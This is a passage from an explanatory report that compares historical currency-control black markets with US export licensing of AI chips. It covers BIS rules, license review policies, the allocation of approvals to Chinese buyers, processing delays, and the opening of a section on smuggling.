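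Dornbusch (2002), in *Malaysia's Crisis*, thought Malaysia was coming out of the crisis before the controls began. He noted that interest rates on ringgit abroad, which rise when investors expect the currency to fall, had dropped to around 10 percent in August, then jumped to 28 percent on the day the controls began. Kaplan and Rodrik, however, put them at 20 to 40 percent just before that day. Dornbusch added that the US central bank soon cut interest rates, which calmed markets everywhere, and that Malaysia had started with much less short-term foreign debt relative to its reserves than South Korea.

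This disagreement is mostly about growth, but it also affects conclusions about enforcement. If few people still wanted to sell ringgit after September 1998, the absence of a black market is weak evidence that Malaysia could have suppressed one. The case may also be unusual, since Kaplan and Rodrik cite research on several countries' controls that found only Malaysia's lowered interest rates and steadied the currency.

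Britain had some success containing the black markets in sterling during the war, with help from foreign governments. Starting with Argentina and Sweden in 1939, other countries agreed to trade sterling at official rates and to send most payments through special accounts. The Bank of England thought these agreements greatly reduced the free markets abroad in which people sold sterling at a discount. Wartime conditions also helped, because ships were scarce and importers needed a separate license for the goods themselves.

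China's controls have lasted much longer. Each resident can normally buy up to $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year, and companies need approval for many investments abroad. Plenty of money has still left. China's reserves fell from about $4 trillion in 2014 to about $3 trillion in early 2017, partly because the central bank was selling dollars to support the yuan, and officials then examined investments abroad more strictly. But the yuan has usually traded in Hong Kong at close to its mainland price. China also earns a large trade surplus, so its officials have not had to defend an official rate nearly as unrealistic as Ghana's or Venezuela's.

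### What closed the gap

In 1983 Tanzania's government arrested large numbers of people it called economic saboteurs, including black marketeers, and set up a special tribunal to try them. Three years later the premium on foreign currency was nearly 800 percent. It might have been higher without the arrests, but they clearly didn't end the dollar shortage that caused it. Ghana's premium fell after the government began a series of large devaluations in 1983. In 1988 Ghana also let private exchange bureaus trade currency legally.

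Britain had dealt with a smaller gap in much the same way. After the war, many foreigners held sterling that they couldn't legally exchange for dollars, and some got around the rule. For example, a merchant could buy £100 of rubber from a British colony, worth $280 at the official rate of $2.80 to the pound. The merchant then sells it to an American for $250 and buys American goods that fetch the equivalent of £120 at home. The merchant loses $30 on the rubber but makes £20 overall. Britain and its partners lose the $280 that the American would otherwise have paid them.

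The Bank of England called the loss of dollars considerable. Stricter rules on who could transfer sterling to whom reduced the trade in discounted sterling to some extent, but it became troublesome again in 1954, after Britain relaxed the rules. In February 1955 the Bank began to support the price of this sterling in New York and Zurich. It kept the price just below the official rate, so the discount was too small for the trade to be profitable.

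Nigeria had the same experience more recently. In 2021 its central bank stopped selling dollars to exchange bureaus, which it accused of supplying the black market, and the premium grew to around 60 percent by early 2023. That June the bank merged its official rates and let the naira fall, and the premium almost disappeared. It rose again within months because dollars were still scarce, then shrank after the official rate dropped steeply again in early 2024.

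Argentina removed most limits on individuals' purchases of dollars in April 2025 and let the peso move within a wide band, with a new IMF loan to strengthen its reserves. The black-market premium on dollars fell from more than 20 percent just before the change to a few percent within weeks. Some restrictions on companies remained.

A government that lifts currency controls but fixes its exchange rate still needs enough dollars to meet demand at that rate. In 1947 Britain let people in a growing list of countries convert sterling into dollars at the official rate, but so many did that it withdrew the right in August. By 1979 the pound was strong, partly because of North Sea oil, and the government abolished nearly all its controls at midnight on October 23. Six enforcement officers stayed on to pursue old offenses, and the *Finance Act 1987* (1987) formally repealed the 1947 Act.

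## Which AI chip exports need a US license, and how is an application decided?

A company can sell most chips to most countries without a US license. For a fast chip, it has to check the destination, the recipient and the intended use, because any one of these can create a license requirement.

### The chip

BIS gives each controlled item an entry on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers fast chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. A data-center chip comes under 3A090.a, the main part of the entry, if it has either

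- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100's area is 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. Another part of the entry, 3A090.b, covers some slower chips.

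BIS can also write to a company and require a license for a chip below these thresholds. In April 2025 it did this for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China with a TPP of 2,368.

### The destination

Before November 2026, exporting listed chips to about 40 countries required a license, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). These were the countries BIS places in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes), except close partners also in Group A:5 or A:6. The November rule extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

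A license requirement isn't necessarily a ban. Much depends on the review policy, which sets the officials' starting position. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the National Law Review (2026) describe the policies now in force:

| Destination | Is a license needed for a listed chip? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, for H200-class chips that meet the January 2026 conditions | Yes | Case by case |
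| Restricted destinations, for all other listed chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Other countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has named every recipient as exempt | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American | Case by case |
| Most others, such as Germany and Japan | Only because of the recipient or the use | Depends on the reason |

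An application to ship to Saudi Arabia therefore starts with a presumption of approval, while one for Singapore, a close US security partner, does not. For the five new countries, officials consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces export controls, and how closely it works with BIS, so a Malaysian company's chances depend partly on what its government does. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

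The new license requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient or the end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft can therefore equip its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same servers needs one.

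The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, which BIS introduced in July 2026 and kept in November. Listed chips need a license unless every final recipient and end user is an exempt party. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists the exempt parties as the UAE government, eight American technology companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two local firms, the AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42. The exemption for the two local firms ends on April 6, 2027, unless they have become US companies by then. Other firms can ask to be exempted, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

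### The recipient

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted destination needs a license wherever it takes delivery. Some exporters began to doubt this after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the relevant text. BIS guidance issued on May 31, 2026, removed the ambiguity, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

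The January 2026 rule treated companies headquartered in China more harshly abroad than at home. An application to export H200s to a Chinese firm in Shanghai could get case-by-case review, but one for the firm's London subsidiary faced a presumption of denial. That may have changed, because A&O Shearman describes the current case-by-case policy as covering companies headquartered in China as well as deliveries to China.

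BIS also keeps an Entity List of organizations that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to supply these organizations, often even with ordinary goods. For some Chinese chip designers on the list, the requirement also covers foreign-made products. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, needs a license even to send these designers the chips they designed.

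A listed company can try to avoid the requirement by buying through an affiliate with another name. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but suspended it two months later. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. The suspension leaves a smaller gap for AI chips than for other goods, since an affiliate with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a license anyway. The suspended rule would matter more for, say, a Malaysian company owned by a listed company in Singapore.

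### The use

Some uses require a license even if the country and the recipient do not. They include weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in restricted destinations and, since November 2026, certain data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies. The exemptions for American firms in Malaysia and for named firms in the UAE don't override these rules.

Use is the hardest of these tests to apply, because it depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know. For example, an exporter selling H100s to a German data center needs a license if it has seen documents showing that the operator will train a model for Chinese military intelligence, even though a sale to that operator in Germany wouldn't otherwise need one. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough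 information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a use that requires a license.

### Chips made in Taiwan

The foundry TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan for Nvidia, AMD and others. The foreign direct product rule covers them because TSMC, like practically every manufacturer of advanced chips, uses American machines and software. The rule applies to any chip fast enough to fall under entry 3A090, even if no American company designed it. If a Taiwanese firm builds the chip into a server, the chip remains subject to US rules, and selling the server from Taiwan to China requires a US license.

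BIS kept this worldwide rule in November 2026 when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A foreign company that ignores it risks being added to the Entity List and losing access to American equipment, which a foundry could hardly operate without.

A foundry may not know who will end up with a chip or what it is for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a data-center chips unless the foundry or the company that packages them can show otherwise. One way is to attest to the finished chip's characteristics. Another is to show that BIS has approved the designer or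 that the designer counts as "authorized".

For designers that are in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five newly licensed countries, or have a parent there, the November 2026 rule removed two of the ways around the presumption. In general, the designer must now be approved by BIS or count as authorized. Foundries and packaging companies also need a license to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight notes that authorized status is open only to designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mainly of US allies. Israel is outside those groups, so if a startup in Tel Aviv designs an AI chip and BIS has not approved the company, TSMC needs a license to ship the chip even to a customer in Germany.

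### How officials decide

Four departments normally share the decision. The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995:

1. The exporter applies to BIS online, describing the item, everyone involved in the sale and the intended use.
2. Within nine days BIS sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, unless it can settle the matter or returns the application as incomplete.
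3. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it doesn't reply, BIS treats it as having no objection.
4. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair comes from Commerce and makes the decision after hearing the others.
5. A department that still objects can appeal to a committee of more senior officials, then to a board of cabinet members, both of which decide by majority vote. The last appeal is to the president.

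The Defense Department can't block a license by itself, but it can force senior officials to review the case. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. But the time BIS spends waiting for an applicant's answers or checking on a foreign buyer doesn't count toward that limit, so an application can lawfully stay open much longer.

Some departments have more influence over the rules than others. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule, describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The Treasury doesn't normally review license applications. WilmerHale takes the announcement's wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

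Case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion. The January 2026 rule sets detailed conditions for getting such a review but doesn't rank the applicants who meet them. India's import licensing had a similar gap in the 1960s.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The manufacturers' specifications show which chips fall below the rule's ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth:

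| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must ship it from the United States. A shipment of H200s directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first, which exposes them to a tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range.

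The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) caps exports of a product to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS counts from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. It measures both quantities by the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP), which for a single product is equivalent to counting chips.

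Suppose a company has shipped 1 million chips of one model to American customers and has already sent 300,000 to China:

Cap: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 chips

Still available: 500,000 − 300,000 = 200,000 chips

If American customers then take another 100,000, the cap rises by 50,000. Chips that an American company installs in Europe don't count, because they are for use outside the United States. At the cap, Chinese buyers would have one chip for every two in America, or a third of the combined total.

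The cap on a chip's sales to China is based on all its past American sales, so a popular older chip starts with a large allowance. Each product has its own cap, so AMD's sales to China don't reduce Nvidia's allowance, and there is no ceiling on the total. But a chip's allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips, and a chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales.

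**American supply.** The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips. It must also certify that the Chinese order won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check the order books for delays, but the capacity claim is much harder to check because it depends on what the foundry would have made without the Chinese order.

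The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will physically secure the chips and prevent military users and other prohibited parties from accessing them over a network. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must list intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It must also verify that the buyer won't share model weights trained on the chips with users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Most of this information has to come from the buyer, who has an interest in getting the chips.

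Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample of its own choosing. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. The tests can reveal whether a chip is faster than the application claims, but not where it goes after export.

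An exporter who meets every condition gets a case-by-case review and can still be refused. An exporter who neither provides the certifications nor commits to provide them before shipping faces a presumption of denial. BIS plans to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

### Permits from other governments

A shipment may also need a permit from the country it leaves or passes through. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required one for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centers there would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Taiwan licenses exports of what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to the list of companies its exporters need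 a permit to supply. Singapore licenses the export and transit of goods on its own control list, but its government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It can prosecute traders who lie to its customs officers or to suppliers about where a server is going. An unlicensed sale from Singapore to China could therefore break American law without breaking Singapore's, if the seller was truthful about the destination.

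## Who gets the chips when approvals are limited, and how long do they wait?

The January 2026 rule doesn't rank applicants, so officials need another way to choose among them when they approve fewer chips than buyers want. Their method affects who gets the computing power and who profits from the shortage.

### Ways to share out a limited supply

Suppose the US government allows exports of 100,000 chips of one model to a country. The manufacturer normally charges $30,000 a chip. Buyers in the country want 250,000 at that price, but only 100,000 at $50,000. Permission to buy at the normal price is then worth about $20,000 a chip, so the license rent on all 100,000 chips is about $2 billion.

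| Method | Who gets the chips | Who gains the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Official discretion | Buyers whom officials choose | Those buyers, unless the manufacturer raises its price |
| Country quota | Depends on who divides the country's share | Local buyers, their government or the manufacturer |
| First come, first served | The quickest applicants | Those buyers, less what they spend on being quick |
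| Fixed charge per chip | Approved buyers who will pay the charge | The government takes a part |
| Auction | The highest bidders | Mostly the government |

The table includes manufacturers because they set their own prices and can therefore take some of the rent from licensing. Nvidia, for example, can charge approved buyers more if they have few alternatives. Under exchange control, by contrast, the central bank sold dollars at the official rate, so the importer with a license got the rent.

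If officials can choose among applicants, they can consider a buyer's military ties, which they have to do if the purpose is national security. But applicants then have a reason to spend money on influence, as Krueger argued about import licenses. A first-come rule gives them less reason to do so, but a smuggler can apply as early as anyone else. The 50 percent cap on sales to China could work like a first-come rule if sales of a chip ever reached it, because later applicants would have to wait for American sales to grow.

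Auctioning licenses would show what they are worth and raise money for the Treasury. Ghana began to auction foreign currency every week in 1986, while dismantling its controls. The highest bidder for chips might be a military contractor or someone who plans to resell them, so the government would have to screen bidders first. An auction could therefore replace only the last part of the officials' decision. The United States has not tried one for chip licenses.

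### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced quotas. It put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and Germany, could buy without a cap, while the restricted destinations could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The same cap applied to Switzerland, with 9 million people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, didn't count toward the cap. BIS planned to presume approval of larger orders until a country had used up its allocation and then refuse them, so buyers within each country would have competed to apply first.

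Large American cloud companies could have applied for a general authorization outside the caps, as long as they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one of these countries. Once local companies had used up a country's cap, an authorized American company could still have built there and rented out computing at a higher price. Much of the extra profit from the cap might therefore have gone to American cloud companies.

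A cap limits how many chips a country can divert, even if officials misjudge some buyers. But it also restricts honest buyers in countries where nobody diverts chips. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked.

In *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a spring 2026 Bloomberg article reprinted by Transport Topics, former BIS head Nazak Nikakhtar praised the agency for dropping the caps. She preferred what she called more stringent case-by-case requirements, such as those in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those requirements are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether BIS treats similar buyers alike.

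### The 25 percent charge and the Gulf investments

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China on the condition that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue. The government collects this as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. They are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

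Who bears the tariff depends on how the manufacturer sets its price. In the example above, if the price stays at $30,000 and the buyer pays the tariff on top, the government gets $7,500 a chip and the buyer keeps $12,500 of the rent. If the manufacturer instead charges as much as the buyer will pay, it can raise its price to $40,000, and the buyer pays $50,000 after a $10,000 tariff. The manufacturer and the government then gain $10,000 each, and the buyer gains nothing.

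Even with the charge, officials still choose who gets the chips. But the charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The sums so far are modest for a government. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, and a quarter of that is $600 million.

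Gulf buyers have obtained chips partly by promising to invest in the United States. In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. That November BIS approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The figure comes from a letter by Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

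Investing $1 billion costs much less than paying $1 billion, because the investor owns something in return. If a Gulf fund earns 6 percent on that investment in America when it could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the condition costs it $20 million a year. If the fund would have made the investment anyway, the condition costs it nothing. The benefit goes to American data center developers and their suppliers, and the Treasury gets only the resulting taxes.

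Such deals also raise suspicions of private favors. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department that UAE officials and entities had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures before BIS gave G42 license-free access to chips. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but one is hard to rule out when the terms are secret.

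### The applications for China

Export license applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets the House Foreign Affairs Committee publish them if it finds withholding them "contrary to the national interest" (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). On November 19, 2026, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used this power to release the applications Nvidia and AMD made between December 2025 and May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

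According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026), BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China, about 26 percent of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. Of the 54 applications, BIS had approved 21, returned nine without a decision and denied one. The other 23 were still pending.

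The table combines figures from iXBT with the split between suppliers from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

| Buyer | Business | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Internet | 150,000 (half from Nvidia, half from AMD) |
| Tencent | Internet | 150,000 (half from Nvidia, half from AMD) |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 99,780 (24,780 from Nvidia, 75,000 from AMD) |
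| Alibaba | Internet | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Internet | 43,000 |
| Li Auto | Cars | 8,260 |
| Great Wall Motor | Cars | 4,800 |
| BYD | Cars | 4,000 |

These eight account for about 61 percent of the approved chips. The figure of 75,000 appears six times if we count each supplier separately, three for Nvidia and three for AMD. This looks like a cap on what each buyer can get from each supplier, although the January rule contains no such limit. If BIS did apply a cap, it acted much like India's officials, who gave firms fair shares when they couldn't rank them.

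Alibaba got only about 8 percent of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. Some of the difference comes from where the chips were to be sent. Nvidia filed five applications to send more than 1.1 million chips to companies belonging to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all five. If the total of 3.4 million includes these chips, as it seems to, BIS approved about 38 percent of the chips meant for China itself.

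The total probably overstates how many chips Chinese companies expected to buy. A buyer that expects officials to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and the same buyer may appear in several applications that cover a single need.

### The criticism and the replies

Mast's committee objected that BIS had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of businesses it accuses of helping China's military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that listed companies had received more than 30 percent of the total. Outlook India reports that he doubted whether Commerce had done a serious security review.

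The dates weaken this criticism somewhat. Eastland and Ford report that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licenses, so about 17 percent of the chips were for a company listed at the time. The Pentagon briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list and then included them again in June. Listing a company also doesn't by itself prohibit exports to it. Still, officials had a fairly strong hint in February that the Pentagon was worried about the other three.

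The committee also found that Nvidia had asked to sell through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee suspects are smuggling fronts. Reporters who visited their offices in China found them empty, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which relays New York Times reporting. Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, later told the committee that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the two firms.

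Teter also described how buyers had commented on the rules for their own purchases. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler sent Teter the proposed security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them on to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits and presented their position on a call with several US agencies. The summary's claim that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions goes further than the evidence. Nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the edits, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were supposed to restrain the same companies that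 commented on them.

Commerce replied that it had followed the January rule and its security requirements. It reportedly added that every Nvidia and AMD allocation was recorded as having a low risk of diversion. The reliability of those assessments depends on how well officials checked. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

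### Why few of the approved chips arrived

The records show that none of the approved chips had left for China by May 11, 2026. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Part of the reason was that Chinese buyers also needed approval from their own government.

Chinese officials want companies to use Chinese processors where they can. In July they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that the companies could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The total might be under 200,000 H200s, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters article from November 2026. Nvidia told investors in an August filing that China's government had restricted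 the sales, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

When a buyer needs permission from two governments, the stricter one sets the limit. The United States had approved nearly 880,000 chips and China apparently fewer than 200,000, so more American approvals would have changed little. Chinese officials also gained control over part of the profit from holding a scarce American license, since the license is worth little to a company that can't bring in the chips.

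Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with mainland China. The number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October and less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter before. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips as sold yet, or the estimate may be much too high.

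Chips stuck in a warehouse lose value to their eventual user even if their price doesn't fall. If a chip has four useful years, a six-month wait uses up an eighth of them. By November Nvidia had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with a US license, without explaining why.

### How long BIS takes

BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* also stops the 90-day clock while officials negotiate license conditions with the applicant or seek assurances from the buyer's government. A resubmitted application counts as new, so if an application is returned without a decision, the 90 days start over when the exporter resubmits it. The procedure does not grant a license automatically when the 90 days run out.

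The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Over the same period the number that BIS processed fell from nearly 38,000 a year to 30,500. From these figures we can estimate how many applications were waiting at a typical moment, using a result from queueing theory called Little's law:

Applications waiting = applications per year × average wait in days ÷ 365

Fiscal 2023: 38,000 × 38 ÷ 365 = about 3,950

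2025: 30,500 × 62 ÷ 365 = about 5,200

The queue therefore seems to have grown by about 30 percent even though BIS handled fewer applications. This estimate assumes that applications arrived about as fast as BIS finished them and that the published averages include all the time an application was open.

The first assumption probably fails for 2025. Transport Topics cites people who say the number of processed licenses fell by roughly 25 percent that year. Another person it cites, who defended the agency, says applications fell by 15 percent. If both figures are right, and in 2024 BIS processed as many applications as it received, a 25 percent fall to 30,500 implies that BIS received about 40,700 applications in 2024 and about 34,600 in 2025. It would then have had around 4,100 more unfinished applications at the end of 2025 than at the start. An average based on finished applications leaves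 out the time those 4,100 had already waited.

Chip companies report longer waits than the official average. Applications to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to figures that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected from members including Intel and AMD. The agency's defender replied that chips for such countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If that is right, the 76-day average covers only unusual applications that officials had reason to examine closely.

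### Two surveys of exporters

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and received 31 usable responses. Its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, found that 56 percent of those who answered the question about wait times reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported an average within the 90-day limit. Companies that sell mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other companies, of which there were only seven.

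The official average and the survey can both be accurate. If 90 percent of applications take 35 days and the rest take 305, the average is 62 days:

0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 305 = 62

A company that applies mostly for difficult licenses would wait about ten months. But CSIS found its respondents through three trade associations that want faster licensing, about two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and companies with bad experiences were more likely to answer. CSIS acknowledges these problems.

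Some respondents had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which small companies are less able to afford. Applicants in India used to pay clerks to move their files. Paying a lawyer is legal, but it also favors applicants with money and contacts.

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, ran a survey in July 2026. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent for one to two years. The survey isn't specific to AI chips, since its 31 respondents came from industries including energy and healthcare.

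Some of its percentages seem to come from even fewer companies. Zheng reports that because of delays, 73 percent of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors, 55 percent had lost sales to other foreign competitors, and 64 percent had lost market share in China. These percentages match 8, 6 and 7 companies out of 11. In a group that small, one company answering differently would move a figure by nine percentage points.

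### Why the waits grew

BIS had 101 fewer employees in spring 2026 than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses had left. The agency's budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

Staff losses may not be the main cause of the delays, since applications had fallen by almost as large a percentage as staff. But even a small staff shortage creates a long queue if it lasts, because unfinished applications accumulate. A new licensing officer also can't immediately replace one with ten years' experience. BIS also suspended licensing in early 2025, and the government shut down for 43 days later that year.

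Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. Earlier heads of BIS rarely intervened in individual cases. The agency's defender denied the claim about Lutnick and said tighter control had caused no backlog. A White House spokesman said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" were over. BIS approved 85 percent of applications in fiscal 2023, but that doesn't show its reviews were careless, because exporters may not apply when they expect a refusal.

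The queue may get longer because the November 2026 rule created new license requirements. Samsung and TSMC soon held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### Do delays send buyers elsewhere?

More than half of the companies that answered CSIS's question said they had lost business because of licensing delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* reports that Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, said in August 2025 that Chinese companies were already making deals with other suppliers. These statements come from people who want faster approvals, and a company may blame a delay for a sale that it lost on price. The Chinese government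 also encourages Chinese buyers to choose domestic suppliers.

Buyers can also switch to weaker chips that don't need a license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to Reuters. That is almost 15 times what Nvidia earned from H200s in China in the quarter to October, although the orders aren't yet sales. At least some of the demand for scarce chips therefore seems to have gone to legal Nvidia products.

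There is less evidence that delay itself pushes buyers into the black market. Reuters reported that Chinese buyers had turned to intermediaries because authorized supply was short. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. But American policy had become more permissive since October 2025, when the United States still barred all H200 exports to China, so slow licensing can't fully explain the increase. Rising demand for AI computing and Beijing's refusal to admit large shipments probably account for much of it.

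## How do controlled chips reach unlicensed buyers, and how many have?

Most of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have described begins with what looks like an ordinary sale. A company outside China orders servers, says it will use them itself, and sends them on to China after delivery. Researchers have tried to estimate how many chips have reached China this way, but much of their evidence comes from accusations not yet tested in court.

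### Front companies and Chinese dealers

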